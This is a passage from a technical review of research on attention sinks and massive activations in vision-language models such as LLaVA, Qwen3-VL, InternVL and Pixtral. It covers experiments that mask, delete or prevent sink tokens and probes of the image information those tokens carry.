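Whether a token is in the least-shared tenth of the image predicts a massive activation much better than whether it is on the background. In nine models, the token with the massive activation was on the background 12 to 24 percentage points more often than a random token would be. Among background tokens, the least-shared tenth of the image contained 50% to 100% of those with massive activations, but only 10% to 12% of all background tokens. For tokens in that tenth, knowing that they were also on the background added little.

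This rule may help with LLaVA-1.5, where the background barely predicts which tokens become sinks, but Ngnawé and colleagues tested it only on the ten models with massive activations. The closest evidence is that the text-only base model, when given LLaVA-OneVision-7B's input vectors, wrote its massive activations into the least-shared token.

The rule predicts where a massive activation will be, but not whether an image will have one. Every image has a least-shared tenth, so having one doesn't distinguish the images with massive activations from the rest, and neither do the typical and smallest token norms in an image. Pixtral-12B also seems to depend heavily on position, since the massive activation is on the second patch of the bottom row in 96% of images.

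The later layers finally determine which token develops the massive activation. Ngnawé and colleagues swapped that token's hidden state with another token's. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the massive activation moved with the hidden state on 15% of images when they swapped at the input, 36% when they swapped near block 12, and 73% when they swapped one block before the switch block. Much of what singles out a token in this model therefore develops inside the language model.

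### Moving a massive activation by shrinking tokens

Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the input vectors influence where the massive activation appears by editing all the tokens in one quarter of the image. In one version, they reduced the tokens' shared part but restored their norms. In the other, they shrank the whole vectors to a tenth of their length, which reduces both the shared part and the norm. The table shows how often the massive activation was in the edited quarter, counting only images that had a massive activation. The unedited figures are below 25% because they always chose the quarter with the largest typical norm.

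| Model | Unedited | Shared part reduced, norm restored | Whole vectors shrunk to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17% | 28% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11% | 30% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11% | 10% | 40% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 19% | 29% | 35% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11% | 28% | 72% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 14% | 21% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 11% | 68% | 0% |
| Pixtral-12B | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Shrinking the tokens in a smaller region can be enough to make the massive activation appear there. When the researchers shrank a block of 25 tokens, about a tenth of the image, the massive activation was inside it on 47% of images in InternVL3.5-8B and 38% in Qwen3-VL-4B, compared with 9.8% expected by chance. This also worked when they moved the block, although the rate in InternVL3.5-8B varied from 34% to 68% depending on the block's position.

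These percentages include both massive activations that moved and new ones. Shrinking a quarter of the tokens raised the number of images with a massive activation from 82 to 136 out of 150 for InternVL3.5-8B, and from 9 to 28 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's 79% must therefore come from images that had no massive activation before.

The table is weaker evidence than the AUC that the shared part matters. In the first six models, reducing only the shared part had a modest effect or none, while shrinking the whole vector had a larger one, so the norm seems to matter in its own right. This may be because the layers' additions can more easily turn a short image token toward the trigger direction. But that can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen2.5-VL-32B the massive activation never formed in the shrunken quarter and instead followed the direction of the tokens.

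## What happens to answers when sink tokens are masked, deleted or prevented

Text-only models depend heavily on their massive activations. Sun and colleagues changed only these values, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The table shows perplexity on WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles) and average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks.

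| Massive activations | LLaMA-2-7B perplexity | LLaMA-2-7B accuracy | LLaMA-2-13B perplexity | LLaMA-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. The model therefore needs the massive activations to be large, but they don't have to vary with the text.

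Image sinks seem to matter much less. Four research groups removed or disabled them, and in most models the answers hardly changed. The tests remove different things, so they support different conclusions, and none of them changes the text sink.

| Study | What the test removes | What remains | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | The text's attention to image sinks | The sinks themselves, which other image tokens can still read | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
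| Fan and colleagues | The whole token, before the first layer | All other tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| Ngnawé and colleagues | The part of the input that triggers the extreme value | The token and the rest of its content | Ten models with massive activations |
| Zhang and colleagues | The part of the key that attracts attention | The token's value vector and hidden state | Ten models, seven with strong sinks |

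### Hiding the sinks from the text

Kang and colleagues used attention knockout to block attention between text tokens and image sinks. At each layer, they treated every image token with a concentration ratio of at least 20 as a sink and set its score with each text token to minus infinity before the softmax. This reduced the sink's weight to zero and redistributed its attention among the remaining tokens. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. Half of the questions are about absent objects.

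Masking the sinks had little effect on performance, whereas masking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. To find out why, Kang and colleagues measured how much each image token $j$ adds to a text token $i$ in one attention head:

$$c_{ij}=\lVert \alpha_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}\rVert$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the image token's hidden state, and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value matrix with its output matrix. On average, sinks contributed much less than other image tokens. This may be partly because some tokens above the threshold of 20 receive little attention. But the sinks that receive heavy attention must have very short value vectors to contribute so little, which is what a "no-op" requires.

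Kang and colleagues note two limits of the masking test. First, forcing attention weights to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, so a change in its answers may come from the disruption itself. Second, they drew new random tokens at each layer, while the sinks stay largely the same. Drawing eight random tokens in each of 30 layers would mask about a third of the 576 image tokens in at least one layer, most of them in only one.

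These limits affect the random comparison more than the sink result. When Fan and colleagues deleted about 170 ordinary tokens from the same model, its POPE score fell only from 85.9 to 84.2. The noticeable damage from masking about eight random tokens per layer is therefore surprising, and part of it may come from the method.

The test shows that LLaVA-1.5-7B can judge whether an object is present without its text tokens attending to the sinks after the sinks have formed. Information from the sink tokens can still reach the text in two ways. Text tokens can attend to them in the first two layers, before their activations become extreme. Image tokens later in the sequence can also attend to them at every layer and pass on what they contain.

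### Deleting the sinks from the input

Fan and colleagues blocked both routes by deleting the sinks before the first layer of the language model. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on twelve benchmarks, which also cover reading text and locating objects. MME is scored out of 2,000 and the others out of 100.

| Benchmark | Task | All tokens kept | Encoder-born sinks deleted | Language-model-born sinks deleted | Both deleted |
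|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Multi-step questions about photographs | 61.9 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| MME | Perception | 1,507 | 1,502 | 1,488 | 1,499 |
| MMStar | Questions that require the image | 33.5 | 33.2 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| MMBench | Multiple choice, 20 abilities | 64.1 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| OCRBench | Text recognition | 31.2 | 31.5 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
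| DocVQA | Documents | 21.5 | 21.9 | 21.5 | 21.9 |
| RefCOCO+ val | Locating a described object | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| RefCOCO testA | Locating a described object | 64.5 | 65.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RefCOCO testB | Locating a described object | 47.4 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 47.4 |
| POPE | Presence of objects | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| HallusionBench | Hallucination and visual illusion | 36.2 | 36.3 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

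Fan and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into four groups and averaged the group scores. The average was 52.7 with all tokens, 52.8 without the encoder-born sinks, 52.7 without the language-model-born sinks, and 52.8 without either. On benchmarks scored out of 100, no score changed by more than 0.6 points, and the largest change on MME was about 1% of the maximum score. When the language-model-born sinks were deleted, the attention they would have received moved to text sinks in the system prompt.

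LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore doesn't need these tokens for any of the tasks in the table. This is stronger evidence than the masking test because no part of the model can use a deleted token. But benchmark scores can stay the same while some answers become correct and others become incorrect, and a token the model doesn't need may still contain information about the image.

The test also does not show that sinks are less useful than ordinary tokens. Fan and colleagues did not delete the same number of random tokens for comparison, but their test of dead tokens allows a rough estimate of the effect. Deleting about 170 ordinary tokens lowered the average by 2.6 points, from 52.7 to 50.1. If the loss is proportional to the number of tokens deleted, deleting ten, about the number of sinks, would lower the average by only 0.15 points, which the test could hardly detect.

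When Fan and colleagues let the sinks that form in the language model skip the second feed-forward network, which normally aligns them with BOS, the average was 52.8. It was also 52.8 when all the other image tokens skipped that network instead. Because ordinary image tokens can do without the network equally well, this result is only weak evidence about the sinks in particular.

### Preventing the extreme values

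Ngnawé and colleagues prevented massive activations from forming on image tokens. In the switch block, they took each image token's hidden state after the attention step, $\bar x_i$, and removed its component along the trigger direction $t$:

$$\bar x_i'=\bar x_i-(t^{\top}\bar x_i)\,t$$

The edit changes only the input to the feed-forward network. The residual connection carries the original vector forward, so the token keeps its earlier content and loses only what the network would have added in response to the trigger.

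The experiment covered the ten models that have massive activations on image tokens, which do not include LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows results for 300 captions and 297 short-answer questions about photographs from the VQAv2 benchmark. A comparison run removed a random direction instead of the trigger direction.

| Model | Captions with a massive activation, before → after | VQAv2 accuracy, before → after | Captions unchanged, trigger removed | Captions unchanged, random direction removed |
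|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 79% → 0% | 72.9% → 72.3% | 79% | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12% → 0% | 73.6% → 73.7% | 81% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41% → 0% | 74.1% → 74.1% | 87% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56% → 0% | 72.0% → 72.0% | 79% | 81% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 16% → 4% | 65.5% → 65.1% | 86% | 89% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62% → 33% | 66.6% → 66.6% | 87% | 89% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 68% → 19% | 67.2% → 67.4% | 85% | 88% |
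| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% → 0% | 73.8% → 73.8% | 85% | 86% |
| Molmo2-8B | 100% → 40% | 68.3% → 68.0% | 53% | 88% |
| Pixtral-12B | 100% → 0% | 61.9% → 64.5% | 13% | 63% |

The massive activations disappeared in six models. In a separate test on POPE, they disappeared in the same six and became 45% to 81% less common in the other four.

Outputs were nearly unchanged in every model except Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B. The other eight gave the same answer as before to 1,599 of 1,600 POPE questions. Their captions changed somewhat more often, but removing a random direction had almost the same effect, differing by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

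Of these eight models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B are more informative than InternVL3.5-38B. They had massive activations for 79% and 56% of captions, respectively, and the intervention prevented all of them. InternVL3.5-38B had a massive activation for only 1% of captions, so preventing them could hardly have changed its results.

POPE is also an insensitive test. When Ngnawé and colleagues zeroed the feed-forward network's entire input for every image token, the typical model still gave the same answer to 99% of the questions, and no model fell below 94%. Since answers rarely change even then, it does not show much when they stay the same after one direction is removed.

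Captions are a more sensitive test, and they changed substantially in Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B. Molmo2-8B kept 53% of its captions, compared with 88% when the researchers removed a random direction, but it kept all 200 of its POPE answers and 99% of its VQAv2 answers. Pixtral-12B kept 13% of its captions, compared with 63% for a random direction, but it kept 93% of its POPE answers and 84% of its VQAv2 answers.

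After the changes, Pixtral-12B's POPE accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, and its VQAv2 accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Its score on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people, rose from 0.125 to 0.283. The higher CIDEr score may reflect a change in caption style or length rather than a better understanding of the images.

Pixtral-12B's switch block is its third layer, so the edit has 37 more layers in which to affect the output. This may explain why even a random direction changed more than a third of its captions, but it can't explain the much larger effect of the trigger direction. Molmo2-8B's switch block is much later, and a random direction affected that model no more than it affected most others.

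In eight of the ten models tested, short answers and captions hardly depend on the massive activations that the edit removed. In Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B, these activations clearly affect longer text. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that the function of massive activations on image tokens is still unknown.

### Taking attention away from the sinks

Zhang and colleagues edited the keys but not the hidden states. At every layer, they selected the image tokens whose keys had a centred cosine above 0.5 with the text sink's key. They set each selected key's component along the text sink's direction to the image's median. If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer qualified, they left that layer unchanged. The edit does not affect queries or values, so text tokens can still attend to a former sink if the rest of its key matches their queries.

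The table shows the results on V\*, where the models chose among lettered options. KL divergence measures how much the edit changed the model's probabilities for the first output token. Zero means no change.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Same answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73% → 73% | 99% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% → 73% | 98% | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 71% → 68% | 94% | 0.001 |
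| Pixtral-12B | 50% → 50% | 97% | 0.002 |
| InternVL3-8B | 70% → 71% | 97% | 0.001 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 64% → 61% | 93% | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68% → 61% | 81% | 0.039 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 68% → 65% | 85% | 0.531 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 44% → 44% | 96% | 0.031 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 39% → 36% | 78% | 0.132 |

The edit changed accuracy by at most three points, and by at most one point on a sample of HR-Bench images, in Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. These four models have strong image sinks and use full attention, which lets every token attend to all earlier ones. In InternVL3-8B, the edit selects less than one token per image and so alters almost nothing, but 3% of the answers still changed. Small differences in the other models may therefore also be noise.

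Most of the freed attention returned to the text sink, and the object the question was about gained none. Fan and colleagues saw a similar shift to the text sinks after deleting image sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

So much attention can move without changing the answers because of the sinks' value vectors. In the four full-attention models, a sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and points in a similar direction to the text sink's (cosine similarity 0.7 to 0.8). At the layer where the sinks are strongest, they hold 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but their contribution is only 3% to 16% as long as the full attention output. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted this contribution, the output kept almost the same direction (cosine similarity at least 0.98).

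Most of this evidence comes from single-letter answers. To test longer outputs, Zhang and colleagues had InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B reason through 60 V\* questions in up to 192 tokens each. The KL divergence stayed at a few thousandths per token and didn't grow as the text went on. The key edit therefore has little effect on short reasoning texts either, at least in these two models.

Zhang and colleagues also tested dropping the sinks entirely partway through a model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, they ranked the image tokens by attention at layer 20 and kept only the top quarter from then on. Ranking by the original attention kept the sinks, while ranking by the edited attention removed them. Both versions gave identical answers, with 73% accuracy. But removing three quarters of the image tokens didn't change the answers either, so the model needs few image tokens of any kind that late.

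### When the edit creates a new sink

Qwen3-VL-2B lost seven points on V\*, 14 on HR-Bench 4K and 13 on HR-Bench 8K. The edit itself seems to have caused these losses, so they may not show that the model needs its sinks. At layer 2, the edit selected tokens whose keys aligned only weakly with the text sink's key. Moving those keys to the median created a new concentration of attention, at nearly 1,000 times the uniform share.

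When Zhang and colleagues edited only the upper three quarters of the layers, accuracy was 65% and 98% of the answers did not change. A second run of the unedited model scored 66%, so the difference is within normal variation. The failure therefore shows that creating a sink can do harm, but not that removing one does.

In Pixtral-12B, removing attention from the sink barely changed the model's answers or reasoning text, but preventing its massive activations changed most of its captions. The attention sink remained without the massive activations. One possible explanation for the difference is that the massive activation normally keeps the sink's value vector short. Without it, the token might still attract heavy attention but add its ordinary content to the text. Measuring the value vectors after preventing the massive activations would test this. Captions may also simply be more sensitive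 than lettered answers and short reasoning texts.

### Giving the sinks' attention to the image

If sinks waste attention, giving that attention to the rest of the image might improve answers. Kang and colleagues tested this with Visual Attention Redistribution, which takes 60% of the attention on text and image sinks and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to the attention they already receive. They applied it only to heads that already focused on the image outside the sinks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.9%, and its MME score from 1,495.5 to 1,513.8.

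When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention from both image and text sinks in every head, the model could no longer generate responses and scored zero on all three benchmarks tested. Zhang and colleagues also changed every head, but took attention only from image sinks. Attention to the relevant object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, while accuracy stayed about the same in both models. The two studies used different models, but the outcomes most likely differed because Kang and colleagues also took attention from text sinks, which many heads may need.

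More attention to the right object therefore does not necessarily produce better answers. But sinks can still do harm when software uses the attention map to choose which part of an image to show a model. Zhang and colleagues had models reason about an image and, when a model became uncertain, showed it an enlarged crop of the region with the most attention. They chose the crop using either the original attention map or one without sinks, and did not edit the model that wrote the answer.

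On V\*, Qwen3-VL-8B's crop contained the centre of a target object for 22% of questions with the original map and 90% with the cleaned one. Across seven models and four benchmarks, cropping raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 with the cleaned one. Models with strong sinks accounted for the whole difference between these averages.

### Gemma-4, where the text sink is out of reach

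The text sink may also explain why zeroing massive activations breaks text-only models while removing image sinks usually does little. Sun and colleagues disabled the text sink, whereas the image interventions leave it available to absorb the attention that had gone to the image sinks. If so, image sinks should matter more when the model cannot attend to the text sink.

Gemma-4 is such a case, because a large image puts the text sink out of reach of its sliding-window layers. Unlike the sinks in the full-attention models, its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. Zhang and colleagues found that the length of the image sinks' contribution is 1.00 to 1.20 times that of the full attention output. It can exceed the total because other tokens' contributions partly cancel it. Subtracting the sinks' contribution changed the direction of the output, whose cosine similarity to the original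 was 0.67 in Gemma-4-12B, 0.41 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.02 in Gemma-4-E2B.

The image sinks therefore supply most of what attention adds to the hidden state in these layers. It is less clear how much the answers depend on them. The key edit changed Gemma-4's outputs on V\*, but it did not remove the sinks. In Gemma-4-12B, for instance, the most-attended token's share of the attention within the image fell only from 15% to 13%. The changed answers therefore result from disturbing the model and do not show how it would perform without sinks.

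The effect also varied between benchmarks. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, the KL divergence was at most 0.002 in all three Gemma-4 models, although Gemma-4-E4B lost four points of accuracy. On the 8K version, the divergence was 0.085 in Gemma-4-12B, well below the 0.531 on V\*. Zhang and colleagues have not found the reason for this difference.

A large contribution may also contain no information about the particular image, since some sinks in vision transformers broadcast nearly the same vector for every image. Replacing the values of Gemma-4's sinks with those from another image would show whether its sinks do this too. If the answers didn't change, the model would need only a constant from these tokens, much as LLaMA-2 needs only the average values of its massive activations.

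## Whether sink tokens carry useful information about the image

A sink can contain information about the image that the model never uses. A model can also depend on a token that is the same for every image, as LLaMA-2 depends on its constant massive activations. Deleting a token therefore tests only whether the model depends on it, not whether it contains information about the image. Researchers have studied what sinks contain by training classifiers on them, translating them into words and comparing them across images. They have tested whether models use that content by giving models only the sinks or by changing how much attention the sinks receive.

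### What classifiers find in encoder-born sinks

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the image from a weighted sum of a token's values. If the probe works on new images, the token contains information about that property. Luo and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of two vision encoders, using photographs from MS-COCO. For each photograph, they averaged all the encoder-born sinks into one vector and five random ordinary tokens into another. They trained each probe on 4,000 examples and tested it on 1,000.

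| Property | Chance | CLIP, ordinary | CLIP, sinks | SigLIP, ordinary | SigLIP, sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category (10 options) | 10% | 51.2% | 86.5% | 64.7% | 85.0% |
| Brightness (4 levels) | 25% | 36.1% | 65.3% | 51.5% | 72.2% |
| Quadrant that contains the object | 25% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Number of objects (1 to 4) | 25% | 44.7% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 59.9% |

Sink tokens contain much more information than ordinary tokens about what the photograph shows and how bright it is, but hardly any more about where the object is. This matches what Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2, where high-norm tokens were also less useful than ordinary ones for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch.

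The comparison favours the sinks, because five random patches out of 576 can easily miss the object. It shows that a few sinks describe the whole image better than a few random patches do, but the sinks may still contain nothing that the other 570 or so tokens lack. A probe trained on the average of all the ordinary tokens would test that.

### Translating sinks into words

Luo and colleagues also plotted how strongly CLIP's patches attend to a given token. Ordinary tokens received attention mainly from their neighbours, while sinks received it from patches all over the foreground or background. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks capture high-level context. But the plots show which patches attend to the sink, not which patches the sink attends to, so they are weak evidence about the sink's content.

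Their word test is more direct. They blocked attention to the image tokens in LLaVA-7B's language model so that the tokens could not exchange information, then passed each token through all the layers and recorded which words the model predicted from it. On 300 images of cats and 300 of people, the words from encoder-born sinks were strongly associated with the main object, while ordinary tokens produced far fewer related words.

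These sinks produce different words for cats than for people, so some information about the image must survive the projector. However, the test covers only two kinds of object, and many of the ordinary tokens presumably came from patches that did not show the object.

### Probing every layer of the language model

Choi and colleagues trained probes at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, and included the sinks that first appear in the language model. They used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. The probes predicted how many objects a scene contained, how large the largest was, and which of eight colours and three shapes were present.

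Both kinds of sink gave higher accuracy than ordinary tokens on all four properties, with the largest gap for the number of objects. On colour and shape, the ordinary tokens gradually caught up in the deeper layers. Accuracy from the sinks stayed stable or rose with depth, so the language model does not erase the information they carry. The ordinary tokens were again five chosen at random from each image, which could easily miss the objects in a CLEVR scene.

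An image sink token can still describe a scene even though it has extreme values in two dimensions. In the text sink, those two dimensions leave almost no room for anything else after normalisation, but a rough calculation suggests that they leave more room in image sinks. In Kang and colleagues' clock example, BOS had a concentration ratio of 54.7, which means that its largest value made up 73% of its squared length. If its second sink dimension has the usual proportion to the first, the two together make up about 98%, leaving about 2% for everything else. The image sink's ratio was only slightly lower, at 51.6, but the same calculation gives about 88%, leaving about 12%.

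### Nearly identical across images

By contrast, Fan and colleagues concluded that sinks are redundant placeholders with no image-specific meaning. Their evidence is that deleting the sinks did no harm and that sinks from different images are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 for sinks that arise in the encoder and above 0.95 for those that arise in the language model.

The word fragments closest to the sinks, "igh" and "jav", have no clear meaning. This is weak evidence that the sinks carry no information about the image, because a token can contain information without resembling the word for it. Most ordinary tokens fail a similar test. Of the tokens that lie on a labelled object, only about 2% match the object's name when they enter the language model, and about 10% do after the seventh layer.

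High similarity does not rule out successful probes either. Suppose the sink vector of image $n$ consists of a part $m$ that all images share and a small remainder $r_n$ that depends on the image:

$$x_n=m+r_n,\qquad \cos(x_n,x_{n'})\approx\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

The approximation assumes that the remainders have a typical length $\lVert r\rVert$, are perpendicular to $m$ and are unrelated to one another. A similarity of 0.99 then means that the remainder is about a tenth as long as the shared part. A linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ computes

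$$w\cdot x_n+b=(w\cdot m+b)+w\cdot r_n$$

The term in brackets is the same for every image, so training can set $b$ to cancel it. The prediction then depends only on the remainder, however small it is compared with the bracketed term.

The remainder may not be small compared with an ordinary token. Luo and colleagues give an example of a sink token with a norm of 177.7 and an ordinary token with a norm of 47.5. A tenth of the sink token's norm is about 18, which is more than a third of the ordinary token's norm.

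This would reconcile the two findings, but it is only a possible explanation. Luo and colleagues probed the encoder's output, whereas Fan and colleagues mainly studied the tokens after the projector, so the remainder's relative size could differ between the two. Measuring similarity and probe accuracy on the same vectors, with and without the shared part, would test the explanation.

### Answering from the sinks alone

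Luo and colleagues tested whether the model can use the information in the sinks by running it with only the sinks that form in the vision encoder as visual input, and then with only the other image tokens. They took 600 image-question pairs from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much each question concerned the whole image. With the sinks alone, the model did well on simple images with general questions. On complex images with questions about details, it did better without the sinks.

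LLaVA-7B did much worse on questions about space and number when it had only the sink tokens. On yes-or-no questions about spatial relations from the BLINK benchmark, its accuracy fell from 67.1% with all tokens to 51.1% with only the sinks, which is close to guessing. Its MME scores fell from 133.3 to 55.0 on position and from 160.0 to 60.0 on counting. An MME score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so random guessing would score about 75. In the smaller TinyLLaVA-0.5B, the counting score fell only from 101.7 to 98.3.

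Luo and colleagues repeated the test on a version of LLaVA-7B they had retrained with DIYSink's two projectors. In the first training stage, each projector learned only from its own tokens. The table includes the original model for comparison. The first three rows are percentages from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, and the last three are MME scores.

| Task | Original model | Two projectors, all tokens | Two projectors, sinks only | Two projectors, no sinks |
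|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 20.9 | 23.4 | 28.9 | 21.8 |
| Algebra | 25.3 | 26.7 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| Logic | 13.5 | 13.5 | 21.6 | 13.5 |
| Code reasoning | 42.5 | 55.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
| Reading text | 125.0 | 130.0 | 130.0 | 132.5 |
| Position | 133.3 | 136.7 | 63.3 | 141.7 |

The sink tokens alone scored lower than the other tokens on the position task (63.3 versus 141.7) but higher on code reasoning (72.5 versus 57.5). Luo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that sinks summarise the image and help with questions that need only a summary.

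The reasoning results are weaker than they look. In code reasoning, which has only 40 questions, the model with only sinks scored 72.5, about what guessing would give, and the other versions did worse than guessing. The lead in logic comes from eight correct answers instead of five, out of 37. The leads in geometry and algebra rest on more than 200 questions each, but the scores are so low that guessing could play a large part.

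The sinks alone scored 130.0 on reading text, far above guessing and almost the same as the other tokens. Either the sinks contain something about the text in the image, or the language model can often pick the right answer from the wording of the question. Luo and colleagues do not report a run with no image tokens, which would distinguish these explanations. The same control would help with the mathematical questions, since a model may answer some of them from the text alone.

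### Changing how much attention the sinks receive

*Nüwa* (2026), a paper on discarding image tokens to save computation, offers evidence on whether LLaVA-1.5-7B uses its sink tokens without removing any of them. It ranks image tokens by gradient-weighted attention, which combines the attention a token receives with how strongly the answer responds to a small change in that attention. The three tokens with the largest norms overlapped with the three highest-ranked tokens by 72% when the model answered questions and by 66% when it located objects. This suggests that the answers are sensitive to the sinks, but the ranking also favors sinks because they receive so much attention.

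Choi and colleagues changed the attention directly. At one layer at a time, they multiplied the keys of the encoder-born sinks by a number $\rho$ and the keys of all other image tokens by $1-\rho$:

$$\alpha_{ij}\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{s_j\,q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad s_j=\begin{cases}\rho & \text{for encoder-born sinks}\\ 1-\rho & \text{for other image tokens}\\ 1 & \text{for text tokens}\end{cases}$$

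They tried eleven values of $\rho$ from 0 to 1 in each of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers. The tasks came from MMStar and from CV-Bench, which tests counting, depth, distance and spatial relations. The table gives the largest gain for each task, leaving out layer 2 (counting from 0), where their later experiments were unstable.

| Benchmark | Task | Unmodified accuracy | Largest gain (points) | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
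| MMStar | Coarse perception | 63.9% | None | – |
| MMStar | Fine-grained perception | 24.7% | 6.5 | 4 |
| MMStar | Reasoning about several objects | 39.3% | 5.9 | 10 |
| MMStar | Logical reasoning | 27.7% | 7.1 | 4 |
| MMStar | Mathematics | 26.9% | 3.1 | 19 |
| MMStar | Science and technology | 17.2% | 12.0 | 6 |
| CV-Bench | Counting | 47.8% | 3.9 | 8 |
| CV-Bench | Depth | 67.0% | 6.2 | 19 |
| CV-Bench | Distance | 48.0% | 5.5 | 6 |
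| CV-Bench | Spatial relations | 66.3% | 3.9 | 4 |

The effect depends on the task and the layer. Coarse perception, which concerns the image as a whole, worsened with every setting. Logical reasoning improved by up to 7.1 points in the early layers but fell slightly in most of the later ones, even with the best setting. Choi and colleagues report that reasoning tasks did better with a $\rho$ above 0.5, which gives the sinks more weight, in 26 of the 32 layers. They conclude that sinks help with questions about the whole scene and can interfere with questions about details.

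The gains probably overstate the effect. Choi and colleagues picked the best of eleven settings by its accuracy on the test questions, and the table then reports the best layer, so some of the improvement must be luck. Most MMStar gains are also on tasks where the unmodified model scored around 25% or lower, and guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%. Almost any change to the model could raise a score of 17.2% by making its answers more like random guesses.

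The method also changes more than the balance between sinks and other tokens. The two factors always add up to 1, so the eleven settings don't include the unmodified model, where both are 1. At $\rho=0.5$, every image key is half its normal size. A token with a score of 4 normally has a weight of $e^4\approx55$ before the softmax divides by the total, but only $e^2\approx7$ after halving. The text keys do not change, so strongly matching image tokens lose attention to the text. A factor of 0 sets a token's score to 0 rather than removing the token, which can increase the attention to a token whose score was negative. Comparing each result with the one at $\rho=0.5$ would show how much depends on the sinks in particular.

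Choi and colleagues then trained a small network to choose $\rho$ for each question, using 10,000 general examples and no information about the type of task. This is better evidence because the network could not choose settings based on their test scores. At layer 10, the network raised accuracy by 0.7 points on MMStar and 2.1 on CV-Bench. It gave the sinks a $\rho$ of about 0.05 for counting and spatial relations, 0.20 for depth and distance, and 0.30 to 0.45 for the MMStar tasks. The model therefore did slightly better when the sinks had less weight, especially on spatial questions.

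Separating the sinks that form in the language model from the ordinary tokens added only a further 0.2 points on average in the sweep. Choi and colleagues attribute this to both kinds of sink containing similar information. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which starts from much higher accuracy, the best settings gained only about two or three points.

### Why deleting the sinks can still be harmless

These results can be compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5-7B does equally well without its sinks, partly because the tasks differ. Fan and colleagues used the perception part of MME, which does not include code reasoning, and they did not use MathVista. A benchmark score also averages over many kinds of question, so if deleting the sinks helps with details and hurts with general questions, the two effects can cancel out.

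The other tokens may contain the same information as the sinks, because a sink that forms in the encoder can only summarise an image that the encoder has also described in hundreds of other tokens. Luo and colleagues' table supports this explanation. Removing the sinks from the two-projector model changed no MathVista score by more than 2.9 points and slightly raised all three MME scores. Removing the ordinary tokens produced the large differences. The sinks can therefore be enough to answer some questions without being necessary.

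For most questions, the sinks cannot replace the ordinary image tokens. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) measured how the probability of the answer changed in LLaVA-1.5-13B when the question could not attend to certain image patches. Leaving the high-norm patches (3.3 per image on average) unblocked gave consistent results on six sets of questions, so access to those patches did not make up for the blocked ones.

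Retraining can also make sink tokens more useful. A projector trained only on sinks has to learn what distinguishes one image's sinks from another's, and it can amplify small differences that a shared projector leaves small. The language model then learns to use the projector's output. The two-projector model can therefore use information that the original LLaVA-7B does not, and its results show what sinks could contribute after such training.

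### Evidence from other models

In the newer full-attention models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the image sinks have short value vectors that resemble the text sink's. Little image-specific information can therefore reach the text through these sinks, whatever their hidden states contain.

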